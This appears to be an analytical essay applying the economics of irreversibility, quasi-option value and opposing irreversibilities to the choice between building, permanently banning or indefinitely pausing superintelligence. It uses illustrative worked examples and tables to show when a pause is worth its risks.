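# Irreversibility and option value in the choice to build, ban or postpone superintelligence

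## The choice and the value of keeping it open

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best human abilities across nearly all domains. No such system exists, but many leading AI companies say they want to build one within the coming decade. Some people want them to go ahead because they expect cures for disease and great wealth. Others fear that humanity would lose control of such a system or die out. Of these, some want a ban that could later be lifted, while others want a permanent one.

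Since the 1970s, economists have studied decisions that cannot be undone, such as logging a forest or building a factory. If people expect to know more later, postponing such a decision has option value, which is the value of being able to choose later instead of committing now. A project can therefore look good on average and still be worth postponing. Whether this reasoning supports postponing superintelligence depends on how final each possible decision is, and on what the world would learn and lose by waiting.

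### The three courses

Going ahead means building superintelligence as soon as anyone can, or after a delay of at most a few years. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) describes one version as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": developers would move quickly until they had the capability, then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. Bostrom does not endorse any particular policy.

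An indefinite pause is a prohibition with no fixed end, meant to be lifted if stated conditions are met. One model is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, which has more than 71,000 signatures. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that stays in place until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Neither condition has a date, and the statement does not name a body to judge whether they have been met. The prohibition would not cover other AI. When the institute, a non-profit, announced the statement, it praised AI tools that could help solve pressing problems.

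Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares belong in the same category. Bostrom points out that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay, although their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for a worldwide prohibition and they propose a treaty of unlimited duration.

A permanent ban is a prohibition that its makers mean never to lift and design to be hard to repeal. In September 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The bill sets a low threshold for superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill,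 includes any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban is meant to be permanent, but a later Congress could repeal it by an ordinary vote, and the bill on its own does little to make repeal harder. An international agreement, which the bill would direct the United States to seek, might do more.

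An indefinite pause would at first have much the same effect as a permanent ban, since both forbid anyone to build superintelligence. They differ in whether the rules include a way to end the prohibition and whether anyone keeps working towards ending it.

Building superintelligence and banning it might both be irreversible. A superintelligence that escaped human control and killed everyone would leave nobody to revise the decision. Even if people survived, they might be unable to switch off a system more capable than they were. A pause could also become permanent. Bostrom describes how one that its supporters presented as brief could become a "de facto permaban". A tightly enforced global agreement would leave no country where development could continue, and a political movement that had made the idea of superintelligence shameful would make the question harder to reopen.

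### Degrees of irreversibility

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, the oil does not arrive when it otherwise would have. In this sense, a six-month delay to superintelligence is as irreversible as human extinction, so the word "irreversible" does not distinguish between them.

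Sunstein suggests thinking of irreversibility as a continuum, based on what it would cost to restore the earlier state of affairs. People can often return developed land to its original condition at considerable expense, but they cannot bring back the dead. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives an intermediate case. After farmers clear a primary forest, a secondary forest may eventually grow that looks the same but has different ecological features. A practical standard for superintelligence is that a decision is irreversible if later decision makers could not undo it, or if undoing it would take more than they are likely to manage.

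Whether a decision counts as irreversible also depends on how one describes it. In Sunstein's example, a government builds a highway in May. The decision is final in the narrow sense that nothing else will happen on that land in May, but a later government can still tear the highway up. The same applies to bans on technology. A ban on superintelligence could be lifted after forty years, but that would not undo the deaths in the meantime from diseases that superintelligence might have cured.

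Permanence alone is not an objection. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, yet nobody proposes special precautions against it. Permanence counts against a change only if the change is large and for the worse. The argument that superintelligence would be "forever" therefore needs a further premise about how likely it is to go badly.

Sunstein finds two separate ideas behind the special worry about irreversible harm. The first, from environmental economics, is lost flexibility. A couple unsure whether they want another child may still do a great deal to keep the possibility open, and a regulator may likewise accept a cost now to be able to respond to whatever happens later. The second, from environmental ethics, is the loss of something distinctive. A person who grieves for an extinct species of tiger is grieving for something unique, not for a lost option. People do not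 value such things on the same scale as money, though Sunstein adds that this does not make them infinitely valuable.

Lost flexibility supports paying what Sunstein calls an "irreversibility premium", an extra amount to avoid closing off a choice. The loss of something distinctive is a reason to doubt calculations that put every good on one scale, but it is not an argument for any particular policy.

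Human extinction would be irreversible on both conceptions, since it would end every later choice and destroy something irreplaceable. A permanent ban on superintelligence fits the idea of lost flexibility better, because nobody has yet had the benefits it would forgo. A supporter of building could reply, with some force, that a flourishing civilisation that never comes about is also a unique loss. Still, only lost flexibility lends itself to calculation, and the first calculations were about forests.

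### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, set out to show how uncertainty about environmental costs should change the evaluation of a project. In their example, as Sunstein retells it, the authorities can either keep a virgin redwood forest for wilderness recreation or open it to clear-cut logging, which is effectively irreversible. The authorities do not yet know how much the standing forest will be worth, but they expect to know more later.

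In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the authorities average the possible values of the forest, weighted by their probabilities, and log it if the expected return from logging is higher. This treats the decision as one they must make now or never. But if they preserve the forest this year, they can still log it next year, and they can use what they learn in the meantime to decide. Logging cannot be undone, so anything they learn afterwards comes too late to change the decision.

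The OECD chapter gives hypothetical figures for such a case. If the forest proves ecologically valuable, preserving it in both periods is worth 320, and preserving it at first and developing it later is worth 140. If it proves to be of little value, permanent preservation is worth only 60, and late development is still worth 140. An authority that preserves the forest until it knows its value, and then decides, gets 320 in the good case and 140 in the bad one, whereas committing today to permanent preservation yields 320 or 60. Waiting is therefore better than committing never to develop, as long as there is some chance that development will prove to be the better use.

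In the same year, the economist Claude Henry published a closely related result in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty* and called it the irreversibility effect. Recognising uncertainty and the prospect of learning lowers the expected net benefit of irreversible development, so preservation, which keeps both choices available, becomes relatively more attractive.

Fisher later restated the model in a form that isolates the error. An analyst who ignores learning picks the option with the higher average value, and so works with the maximum of the averages. A decision maker who expects to learn will pick whichever option turns out to be better in each case, and so should work with the average of the maxima:

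average of the maxima: E[max{develop, preserve}]

maximum of the averages: max{E[develop], E[preserve]}

Here E stands for the expected value, or probability-weighted average. Jensen's inequality implies that the average of the maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the averages, and it is strictly larger whenever the news might change the decision. Fisher (1997) concedes in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that using averages in place of uncertain benefits "may seem irrational", but generations of cost-benefit analysts did it, and Fisher admits to having been one of them.

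Waiting has this extra value even if the decision maker in the model cares only about average outcomes and not about risk. Arrow and Fisher called it "quasi-option value" because environmental economists were already using "option value" for a different quantity, which arises from risk aversion and can be positive or negative.

How much better must development look before it makes sense to start at once? Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, derives the threshold for a simple case with two periods. Suppose that on present knowledge development looks better in the second period. An analyst who ignores learning will then develop today if doing so brings any gain at all in the first period. A decision maker who expects to learn should develop today only if

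first-period gain > α × (1 − π) × (Pʰ − D)

where (1 − π) is the chance that the land turns out to be more valuable preserved, Pʰ is its value in that event, D is the value of development in the second period, and α discounts the future. The right-hand side is the expected regret: the chance that the decision maker will wish to take the decision back, multiplied by how much it would then be worth to do so. Economists have compared it to a tax on developing early. A planner who ignored learning but had to pay the tax would make the right decision anyway.

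### Quasi-option value and simple option value

The advantage of waiting has two parts, and for superintelligence it matters which of them accounts for the advantage. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates them in a two-period model. In the first period the decision maker either acts or refrains. Acting is irreversible, so it leaves no choice in the second period. A decision maker who refrains can still act in the second period, when the uncertainty has been resolved.

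Four quantities are enough to describe the decision. In Traeger's notation, a 1 in brackets means acting in the first period and a 0 means refraining. The superscript shows what the decision maker takes into account: n for a choice between now and never, p for the possibility of postponing, and l for learning.

- Vⁿ(1) is the value of acting now.
- Vⁿ(0) is the value of never acting.
- Vᵖ(0) is the value of refraining now and choosing again later, with no new information.
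- Vˡ(0) is the value of refraining now and choosing again later, once the facts are in.

The net present value of the project, the figure that an ordinary analysis produces, is the gap between acting now and never acting:

NPV = Vⁿ(1) − Vⁿ(0)

Simple option value is what it is worth to be able to act later even if nobody learns anything:

SOV = Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0)

Quasi-option value is what the learning adds for someone who has waited:

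QOV = Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0)

Neither option value can be negative, because a decision maker who has an extra choice or an extra piece of information is free to ignore it. Added together they give Vˡ(0) − Vⁿ(0), the whole advantage of an informed wait over never acting. Traeger's decision rule follows directly: act now only if

NPV > QOV + SOV

In an ordinary analysis, the only test is whether net present value is above zero. That would be correct if the alternative to acting today were never acting, but a decision maker who waits usually gives up much less than the whole project, since most of it may still be available later. Simple option value accounts for this. Someone who counted quasi-option value but not simple option value would set the threshold for acting too low and act too soon.

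Writers on business investment often use a different measure, named after Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. It is the net gain from being free to wait and learn, calculated as the best the decision maker can do with that freedom minus the best they can do if they must act now or never. Fisher argued in 1997 that this measure was formally the same as quasi-option value, but Traeger shows that the two can differ.

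Quasi-option value is easy to double-count. The OECD chapter, quoting the economist Myrick Freeman and colleagues, describes it as "a benefit of adopting better decision-making procedures" and rejects adding it to the benefits of preservation, such as recreation and wildlife. Anyone who has worked out the best plan, with waiting among the options, has already counted it. An advocate of a pause who argued that waiting would allow a wiser decision, and then claimed option value as a further argument for the pause, would be counting the same benefit twice.

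There is little evidence on how large these values are in practice, and it is mixed. The OECD chapter cites a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but quasi-option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forest is worth to the rest of the world. It also cites a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa. The compensation they implicitly wanted for committing at once, instead of waiting a year to learn more, was over 75% of what they would pay on average for the improvement. The Clear Lake figures can't be applied to superintelligence, but the Costa Rican result suggests that a dispute about option value may turn out to be mostly a dispute about how good or bad the outcomes are.

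### A worked example

Suppose that superintelligence can lead only to success, worth 100, or catastrophe, worth 0, and that the chance of success is 50%. A future without superintelligence is worth 30. These numbers only illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates, so readers can substitute their own.

| Course | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Build now, Vⁿ(1) | ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 | 50 |
| Never build, Vⁿ(0) | a future without superintelligence | 30 |
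| Wait, learn nothing, then choose, Vᵖ(0) | the better of 50 and 30 | 50 |
| Wait, learn everything, then choose, Vˡ(0) | ½ × 100 + ½ × 30 | 65 |

Building now has a net present value of 20 relative to never building, so someone using an ordinary analysis would go ahead even though half of the possible futures are catastrophes.

The decision maker could also wait. If they learn nothing while waiting, they face the same choice afterward and build, for an expected 50. Never building yields 30, so the ability to build later adds 20, which is the simple option value. If they instead learn whether superintelligence would succeed, they build in the half of cases where it would, for 100, and refrain in the other half, for 30. The average is 65. Quasi-option value is the difference between 65 and 50, which is 15.

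The two option values sum to 35, which exceeds the net present value of 20, so by Traeger's rule the decision maker should wait. Waiting is worth 15 more than building now. The Dixit–Pindyck value is also 15. It equals the quasi-option value here because delay itself loses no value, so waiting without learning anything is worth as much as building now.

Graham-Tomasi's reasoning gives the same 15 in a different way. A decision maker who builds today has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, worth 0, and regretting not having chosen a future without superintelligence, worth 30. The expected regret is half of 30, or 15. It must be weighed against the gain from building today instead of one period later, which is zero in the example.

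Waiting also beats never building, and by a wider margin, 65 against 30. This holds even if the odds of success are worse than even. With a 20% chance of success, building now would be worth 20, and an ordinary analysis would favour the ban at 30. Waiting and then deciding with better information would be worth 44, because one time in five it would lead to a success that the ban rules out. Option value thus counts against committing early to either building or a ban.

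### What the example assumes

The example assumes that nobody dies during the wait, that nothing else goes wrong, and that a later success is worth as much as one today. Bostrom objects to treating the choice to forgo superintelligence as a safe baseline, since about 170,000 people die every day and other catastrophic risks continue. Even in simple models, delay can make acting now better than waiting. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and has an even chance of returning either 4 or nothing, so its net present value is 1. Postponement multiplies the value of the whole project by a discount factor β. Simple option value is then β and quasi-option value is half of β, and waiting is the better choice only if β is above two thirds. In the superintelligence example, waiting remains better as long as the total loss from delay is less than 15.

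The example assumes that by waiting through the first period, the decision maker learns for certain whether superintelligence would succeed, without having to build it. If waiting taught them nothing, quasi-option value would be zero, and waiting and building would be worth 50 each. The case for delay would then disappear, although simple option value would still be 20. In the words of the OECD chapter, if the ignorance cannot be resolved "then nothing is to be gained by delay". In one respect, however, the example is less favourable to waiting than it might be, because waiting does not improve the odds of success. In Bostrom's models, the risk falls over time as safety research advances.

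This section treats building superintelligence as a single step, taken in full or not at all. Bostrom makes the same simplification but acknowledges that the real process may be a series of small advances and deployments with no moment of launch. The simplification is not a serious problem, at least in the case that Graham-Tomasi works through. There, a planner can develop part of the land, and each further plot brings a smaller benefit than the one before. The prospect of learning reduces how much the planner develops at first, and never increases it.

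The numbers place all the outcomes on one scale. Someone moved by Sunstein's second conception, the loss of something distinctive, may deny that human extinction and the absence of superintelligence can be scored as 0 and 30 on the same scale. People who accept a common scale will still assign different numbers, depending on whether they judge the choice by its effects on people already alive or give most weight to the very long-run future.

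Finally, the choice stays open. One decision maker acts for the whole world, no rival builds during the wait, and the decision maker can still choose whether to build when the wait ends. The calculation changes if that choice is lost, because acting and refraining may each cause permanent losses, a situation known as opposing irreversibilities. A pause that became a permanent ban would be worth 30, which is 20 less than building at once.

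## When building and banning are both hard to undo

The authorities in the forest example can wait safely because the redwoods remain standing while they decide. Many decisions can't be postponed so safely. A government that delays limiting a pollutant lets it build up, while one that imposes the limit makes firms spend money they cannot recover. Most economic work on opposing irreversibilities of this kind concerns pollution, and its results are less clear-cut than Arrow and Fisher's. They are relevant to superintelligence because a pause is also a policy that someone has to impose, at a cost, and that can go wrong.

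### Sunk costs and sunk benefits

A cost is sunk if those who pay it cannot recover it. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, points out that policies to protect the environment almost always impose such costs. A power company that has fitted scrubbers to its chimneys cannot get the money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. This is a reason to wait for better evidence, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis is biased towards adopting the policy because it ignores that reason. But pollution can also do lasting damage. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years after emissions fall, and some ecosystems never recover. Preventing such damage brings what Pindyck calls a sunk benefit, and leaving it out biases the analysis against the policy.

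The corrections have opposite signs, so it takes a calculation to find out which is larger. Pindyck (2001) works through an invented case in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*. Firms emit 300,000 tons a year of a pollutant whose accumulated stock decays at 2% a year. Each ton in the stock does $20 of damage a year. In ten years everyone will learn whether the damage per ton from then on is $10 or $30 a year, with even odds. A policy that ended the emissions permanently would cost $2 billion, none of it recoverable. At a discount rate of 4%, the expected benefits are $2.5 billion, so under an ordinary analysis the policy should be adopted at once.

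Pindyck instead compares adopting the policy now with waiting ten years and adopting it only if the damage proves high. By waiting, society keeps its $2 billion for the moment and has only an even chance of having to spend it later. This saving is the opportunity cost of adopting now:

K × (1 − ½e^(−rT)) = $1.330 billion

Here K is the cost of the policy, r is the discount rate and T is the ten-year delay. Waiting allows ten more years of emissions, which do $0.824 billion of harm. If the damage then proves low, society never adopts the policy, and the continued emissions add an expected $0.419 billion. The total harm of $1.243 billion is $87 million less than the saving, so waiting is better.

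Small changes to the assumptions reverse the answer:

| Assumption (amounts in $ billion) | Opportunity cost of adopting now | Opportunity benefit of adopting now | Better course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait |
| Pollutant decays at 1% a year, not 2% | 1.330 | 1.492 | Adopt now |
| Society can recover 90% of the policy's cost | 0.726 | 0.824 | Adopt now |
| Later damage is $0 or $40 a ton, not $10 or $30 | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait |

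Slower decay makes the damage last longer, which favours acting early. Being able to reverse the policy cheaply also favours acting early, but here the option to reverse has no value unless society can recover at least 62.5% of the policy's cost. If it could recover less, it would keep the policy even after learning that the damage was low.

In the last row of the table, waiting becomes more attractive even though the average damage is the same as before and the worst case is worse. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". The value of waiting for news depends only on the low damage figure, because that is the case in which society would regret having spent the money. If the damage proves high, society will want the policy whether or not it waited.

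For superintelligence, the policy is a prohibition and the lasting damage is an irreversible catastrophe. Someone who thinks a superintelligence could never be switched off is in the position of the second row and has a reason to prohibit it early. The third row implies that a rule people can easily lift is worth adopting sooner than one they cannot. That favours an indefinite pause over a permanent ban, if the pause really can be lifted. Pindyck doubts that policies in general are easy to reverse, because adopting one uses a lot of political capital that cannot be recovered, and changing one already in place is hard.

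In a fuller version of the model, where news arrives continuously and society can adopt the policy at any moment, Pindyck finds that waiting is so valuable that, on the central assumptions, society should hold off until the benefits are more than twice the costs. This result counts against a pause on superintelligence, because "waiting" in Pindyck's model means that emissions continue. The equivalent for superintelligence is to let development go on while governments gather evidence about whether to stop it.

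### Getting stuck in either direction

Pindyck's basic model treats the policy as certain to be irreversible. *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility* (Viscusi, 1985) studies the common case where people know only that they might be unable to change course. The best initial investment is smaller than it would otherwise be if it might be impossible to scale down later, and larger if it might be impossible to scale up. When both risks are present, the best initial investment can be either smaller or larger.

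Both fears come up in arguments about superintelligence. A broad prohibition might be hard to loosen, which is a reason to begin with a narrow one. But once companies have spent more money and more people depend on their products, a narrow prohibition might be hard to broaden, which favors beginning with a broad one. Viscusi's result implies that choosing between them requires some estimate of how likely each problem is. *Irreversible environmental investments with uncertain benefit levels* (Viscusi, 1988), a later paper, reaches a similar conclusion about costs that change over time. For instance, if every strengthening of a policy carries a fixed cost, the best initial policy may be larger than, smaller than or the same as the one a short-sighted planner would choose.

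*Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design* (Pommeret and Prieur, 2009) puts both irreversibilities into one model with no end date. Society gains from emitting, but the accumulated pollution does damage that varies unpredictably over time. Emissions can't fall below zero, so if the stock of pollution turns out to be too large, society's one remedy is to pay a sunk cost per ton, once, to bring it down to the level it wants.

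The impossibility of negative emissions is a reason to pollute less than an analysis that ignores irreversibility would recommend. Being able to clean up later is a reason to pollute more, because it makes a mistake less serious. Pommeret and Prieur find that the balance depends on the price of cleanup. If it costs less than about $10 per ton of carbon dioxide, the optimal level of pollution is higher than in an analysis that ignores irreversibility, and if it costs more, the optimal level is lower. They take the actual price to be $27.28, a figure from a climate-economy model by the economist William Nordhaus. This is well above $10, so their result favors polluting less, although they expect it would weaken if society could clean up more than once. Earlier studies had concluded that ignoring irreversibility makes policy too strict. Pommeret and Prieur say their result differs because only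 the irreversibility of the policy had any effect in those studies.

Clean-up in the model corresponds to repairing or shutting down a superintelligence after someone has built it. A person who expects this to be easy can accept economists' arguments about irreversibility and still consistently favour building. Expecting it to be impossible corresponds to an infinite price for clean-up, in which case society in the model never cleans up and pollutes less.

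Great uncertainty can favour either delay or immediate action. In Pindyck's table it favours putting the policy off. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reach the opposite result with a different kind of uncertainty, about how much of the pollutant will accumulate. When this uncertainty is small, the two irreversibilities favour opposite choices and there is no simple rule. When it is large enough, society should cut emissions immediately, because damage in their model rises more than in proportion to the stock, so wider swings in the stock raise the average damage. Pindyck had held the average fixed. High uncertainty about the effects of superintelligence therefore does not by itself support either a pause or going ahead. One also has to say whether the uncertainty makes the expected outcome worse.

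### Where the irreversibility effect fails

Arrow, Fisher and Henry used simple models to show that the prospect of learning makes a rational planner more reluctant to commit. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, asked how far the result extends. In Epstein's framework, a person makes a choice, receives some news, makes a second choice, and then finds out how things are. Epstein compares two versions of the problem that begin with the same uncertainty and differ only in how informative the news will be.

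The effect always holds for an irreversible, all-or-nothing choice. Expecting better information doesn't change the value of committing, because the information comes too late to use, and it can only increase the value of holding back. So anyone who would hold back when expecting worse information would also hold back when expecting better information. Building superintelligence in a single step is such a choice, as long as holding back keeps both options open.

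Choices of degree are harder. Epstein considers a person who divides a sum of money between spending and saving over three periods. Money spent in the first period is gone, so spending is partly irreversible. Before deciding how much to save in the second period, the person will learn something about the return on those savings. This gives them a reason to save more at the start, so that they have more to invest once they know more. But better-informed investment also improves their prospects on average, which lets them spend more today. Which effect is larger depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion. This measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as a person gets richer. If the coefficient is below 1, the prospect of better information increases saving. Above 1 it reduces saving, which is the reverse of the irreversibility effect, and at exactly 1 it makes no difference.

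Epstein also gives a general test for whether more informative news should raise or lower the first choice. Let J(x, ξ) be the best the person can expect from the second choice onwards, given a first choice x and the beliefs ξ they hold after the news. The slope of J with respect to x is what a little more x today will be worth later. More informative news spreads out the beliefs the person might end up with. If the slope is a convex function of those beliefs, the spread raises its average, again by Jensen's inequality, and the person should choose more x. If it is concave, the spread lowers the average and they should choose less. If it is neither, more informative news can push the choice in either direction.

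Global warming is one of the ambiguous cases. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions. In the working-paper version, they also tested the question in an empirical model. For most values of its parameters, the prospect of learning more about the damage was a reason to cut emissions less now. Many economists had assumed it was a reason to cut them more.

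Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, explain what is going on. They imagine two societies that face the same risk from a possibly toxic product, where only one of them expects science to reveal how toxic it is. The society that expects to learn can wait and adapt its behaviour to the findings, a strategy that they call "learn then act". If it does so, however, it will carry a larger risk into the future, and that is a reason to cut back early, or "act then learn". Early caution wins only if

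prudence > 2 × absolute risk aversion

Prudence here means how strongly a person tends to save more when future income becomes riskier. For the standard preferences with constant relative risk aversion, the condition is that the coefficient of risk aversion is below 1, the same threshold Epstein found for savings. In both the warming and savings problems, the first choice affects later welfare directly. For example, carbon dioxide emitted today does harm later whatever anyone then decides. In the forest model, the first choice affects later welfare only through the options it leaves.

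Defenders of the irreversibility effect think critics have exaggerated the importance of these exceptions. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that several conditions in the literature are sufficient for the effect but not necessary, so a model can show the effect without meeting them. They accept the savings example as a true exception, but in their simulations, which separated risk aversion from willingness to shift consumption between periods, it arose only when that willingness was low. They regard this as a special case because analysts of public projects normally just add up discounted benefits over time.

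Narain and colleagues also reinterpret an example in which a firm has to order machines before it knows the price of its product. Epstein had found that better information might lead the firm to order more machines or fewer. They reply that the more flexible order is sometimes the small one and sometimes the large one. If workers can easily replace machines, a small order keeps the firm's options open because it can still expand with few machines. Otherwise, it needs a large order to be able to expand. In both cases, the firm moves towards the order that gives it a wider range of possible output. The same reasoning suggests that doing as little as possible may not be the best way to keep the choice about superintelligence open. A world that dismissed its AI researchers and dismantled its laboratories would have fewer options in thirty years than one that kept them working on safety under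 a prohibition.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* offers a more convenient test: the effect holds if information is worth more to a decision maker with more flexibility. A single irreversible step passes easily, because information about whether to build is useless to someone who has already built. Gradual development may not pass. Saphores and Carr note that the effect can fail when some development itself provides information, and people might learn more about the safety of advanced AI by building it in small steps than by stopping. Even then, it matters whether they can reverse those steps. *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* (2014) argues that even sceptics about human-caused global warming have a reason to cut emissions, because the change would help to reveal the cause. Raising emissions would also be informative, but it is the inferior experiment because nobody can reverse it.

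### Whether a pause is a neutral place to wait

When two choices are both hard to undo, their irreversibilities can either offset or reinforce each other, depending on what happens while the decision maker waits. In Pindyck's model, society either adopts the policy or continues to pollute, so every year of waiting is a year of pollution. The irreversibility of the damage is therefore a reason to adopt the policy now, and the irreversibility of the policy is a reason to wait. If society could instead stop the pollution temporarily, at no cost and without committing to anything, both irreversibilities would be reasons to do so.

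Finance theorists have studied the second kind of problem. Bobtcheff and Villeneuve (2007), in *To Invest or Not To Invest*, consider an investor who can carry out either of two irreversible projects but not both, while prices keep changing. They prove that the investor should never commit when the two projects would pay the same, however large the payoff, because a little more news will show which is better. Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve (2003), in *Irreversible Investment in Alternative Projects*, find a related pattern for a choice between a small project and a large one. The range of prices at which it makes sense to invest can split in two, and the investor should wait when the price is in the gap.

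The numerical example shows the same pattern if building and a permanent ban are the two irreversible projects. If the chance of success is 30%, building now is worth 30, the same as a future without superintelligence. Waiting, learning the truth and then choosing is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 30, or 51, which is 21 more than either. Waiting beats the better of the two by only 15 at even odds and by 14 at a 20% chance of success. It is therefore worth most to people who value building and banning about equally.

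This is the best abstract argument for a pause, but it depends on the pause being neutral. A pause is not the current default, because companies are trying to build more capable systems. A government that only postpones its decision about a ban is therefore in the position of Pindyck's polluting society. People who say "Let us wait until we know more" may want opposite policies, because the phrase can mean waiting to build or waiting to ban.

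To stop development while they decide, governments would have to pass laws, agree on a treaty and police it, which would take money and effort they could not recover. The pause could become impossible to lift, or it could break down, with someone building superintelligence in secret or in a hurry. Even a pause that worked would postpone whatever good superintelligence might do. A pause could still be the right choice, but like any other intervention it has to be justified against the alternatives. A small extension of the example shows what that requires.

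### A pause that can fail

Let W be the value of pausing with the intention of deciding later:

W = 30q + rL + (1 − q − r)[λI + (1 − λ)U] − c

The symbols have the following meanings. As before, the figures are illustrations and not estimates.

- q is the chance that the pause becomes permanent. The world then gets a future without superintelligence, worth 30.
- r is the chance that someone builds recklessly during the pause.
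- L is the value of reckless building, set at 30. This is what building is worth if the chance of success is 30% instead of 50%.
- λ is the chance that by the end of the pause the decision maker has learned whether superintelligence would succeed.
- I is the value of choosing with that knowledge, which is 65.
- U is the value of choosing without it, which is 50, because an uninformed decision maker would build.
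- c is the cost of delay, set at 2.

The first two terms cover the ways the pause can fail. The third covers a pause that survives, after which the decision maker chooses with or without the knowledge. Building now is still worth 50. If q, r and c are all zero and λ is 1, the formula gives 65, the result for a neutral pause with full learning.

Three cases show how much the answer can vary. In the first two, the decision maker has an even chance of learning the truth, so a pause that survives is worth ½ × 65 + ½ × 50, or 57.5.

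| Case | Calculation | W | Better course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sturdy pause: q = 0.05, r = 0.05, λ = 0.5 | 1.5 + 1.5 + 0.9 × 57.5 − 2 | 52.75 | Wait |
| Fragile pause: q = 0.2, r = 0.1, λ = 0.5 | 6 + 3 + 0.7 × 57.5 − 2 | 47.25 | Build now |
| Pause without learning: r = 0.05, λ = 0 | 30q + 1.5 + (0.95 − q) × 50 − 2 | 47 at most | Build now |

The sturdy pause beats building now by 2.75, far less than the 15 by which a neutral pause with full learning wins. The fragile pause has a 30% chance of failing one way or the other, which is enough to make building now better. Without learning, W is 47 − 20q, where q is the chance that the pause becomes permanent. W is therefore at most 47, and waiting never wins. Even if q and the risk of reckless building were both zero, W would be only 48, because the decision maker would lose value through the delay and then do what they could have done at the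 start.

How likely can it be that the pause becomes permanent before waiting stops being worthwhile? With r at 0.05 and λ at 0.5, the formula simplifies to

W = 54.125 − 27.5q

This equals 50 when q is 0.15. A decision maker who thinks the pause has less than a 15% chance of becoming permanent should wait, and one who thinks the chance is higher should build. As q rises from zero, the value of the best available course falls steadily until q reaches 0.15, then stays at 50 because the decision maker builds instead of pausing. This is a simple case of Viscusi's 1985 proof that the best attainable value is a convex function of the probability of irreversibility.

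### Which inputs decide the result

In the sturdy case, any one of the inputs could overturn the result if it changed far enough while the others stayed the same:

| Input | Value in the sturdy case | Value at which waiting and building are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the pause becomes permanent, q | 5% | 15% |
| Chance of reckless building, r | 5% | 15% |
| Chance of learning the truth, λ | 50% | about 30% |
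| Cost of delay, c | 2 | 4.75 |

The first two rows match only because L happens to equal the value of a permanent ban, 30. If a reckless builder were certain to cause a catastrophe, L would be zero, and each percentage point of r would lower a pause's value about twice as much as a point of q. The sturdy pause would still have the highest value, but it would fall to 51.25.

Learning matters more than its row in the table suggests, because nothing else in the formula can make waiting better than building at once. But even a decision maker who was sure to learn the truth would do better to build at once if q and r together exceeded about 37%.

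The values of the outcomes matter as much as the probabilities. Suppose success were worth 200 instead of 100. Building now would be worth 100 and waiting with full learning 115, so the gain from learning would still be 15. The gain stays the same because it comes entirely from the cases in which the decision maker would regret having built, which is Pindyck's good news principle with the roles reversed. But the value of success does determine how much the world loses if the pause becomes permanent. If reckless building still has a 30% chance of success and r, λ and c are unchanged, the threshold for q falls from 15% to about 4%.

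A worse catastrophe has the opposite effect. If it counted as −20 instead of 0, building now would be worth 40, the gain from learning would rise to 25, and the threshold for q would be about 39%. Two people could therefore agree on every probability in the model and still disagree about a pause, because one is thinking mainly of superintelligence's possible benefits and the other of the harm it might do.

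The best choice also depends on the chance of success. At even odds a permanent ban is never the best course, but for someone who puts the chance at 20%, the choice is between a pause and a ban. That person would lose little if a pause became permanent, because it would lead to the same future as the ban they would otherwise have chosen, and they have more to fear from reckless building than from a permanent pause.

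The next table shows the range of estimated probabilities of success for which each kind of pause is the best choice. Below that range a permanent ban is best, and above it building now is best. The loss from delay is 2 throughout, and reckless building is always worth three fifths as much as building now, the same proportion as 30 to 50. The comparison somewhat favors the ban because it assumes the ban is certain to hold.

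| Kind of pause | Chance of success for which pausing is best |
|---|---|
| Never fails, full learning | 3% to 93% |
| Sturdy: q = 0.05, r = 0.05, λ = 0.5 | 10% to 63% |
| Fragile: q = 0.2, r = 0.1, λ = 0.5 | 16% to 42% |
| No learning: r = 0.05, λ = 0 | None |

If the pause is close to neutral, nearly everyone who is not already certain should support it, from the fairly optimistic to the very worried. As the pause becomes more fragile, the range of people who should support it narrows at both ends, but sooner and more at the optimistic end, because optimists lose most if the pause never ends.

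## The case for an indefinite pause

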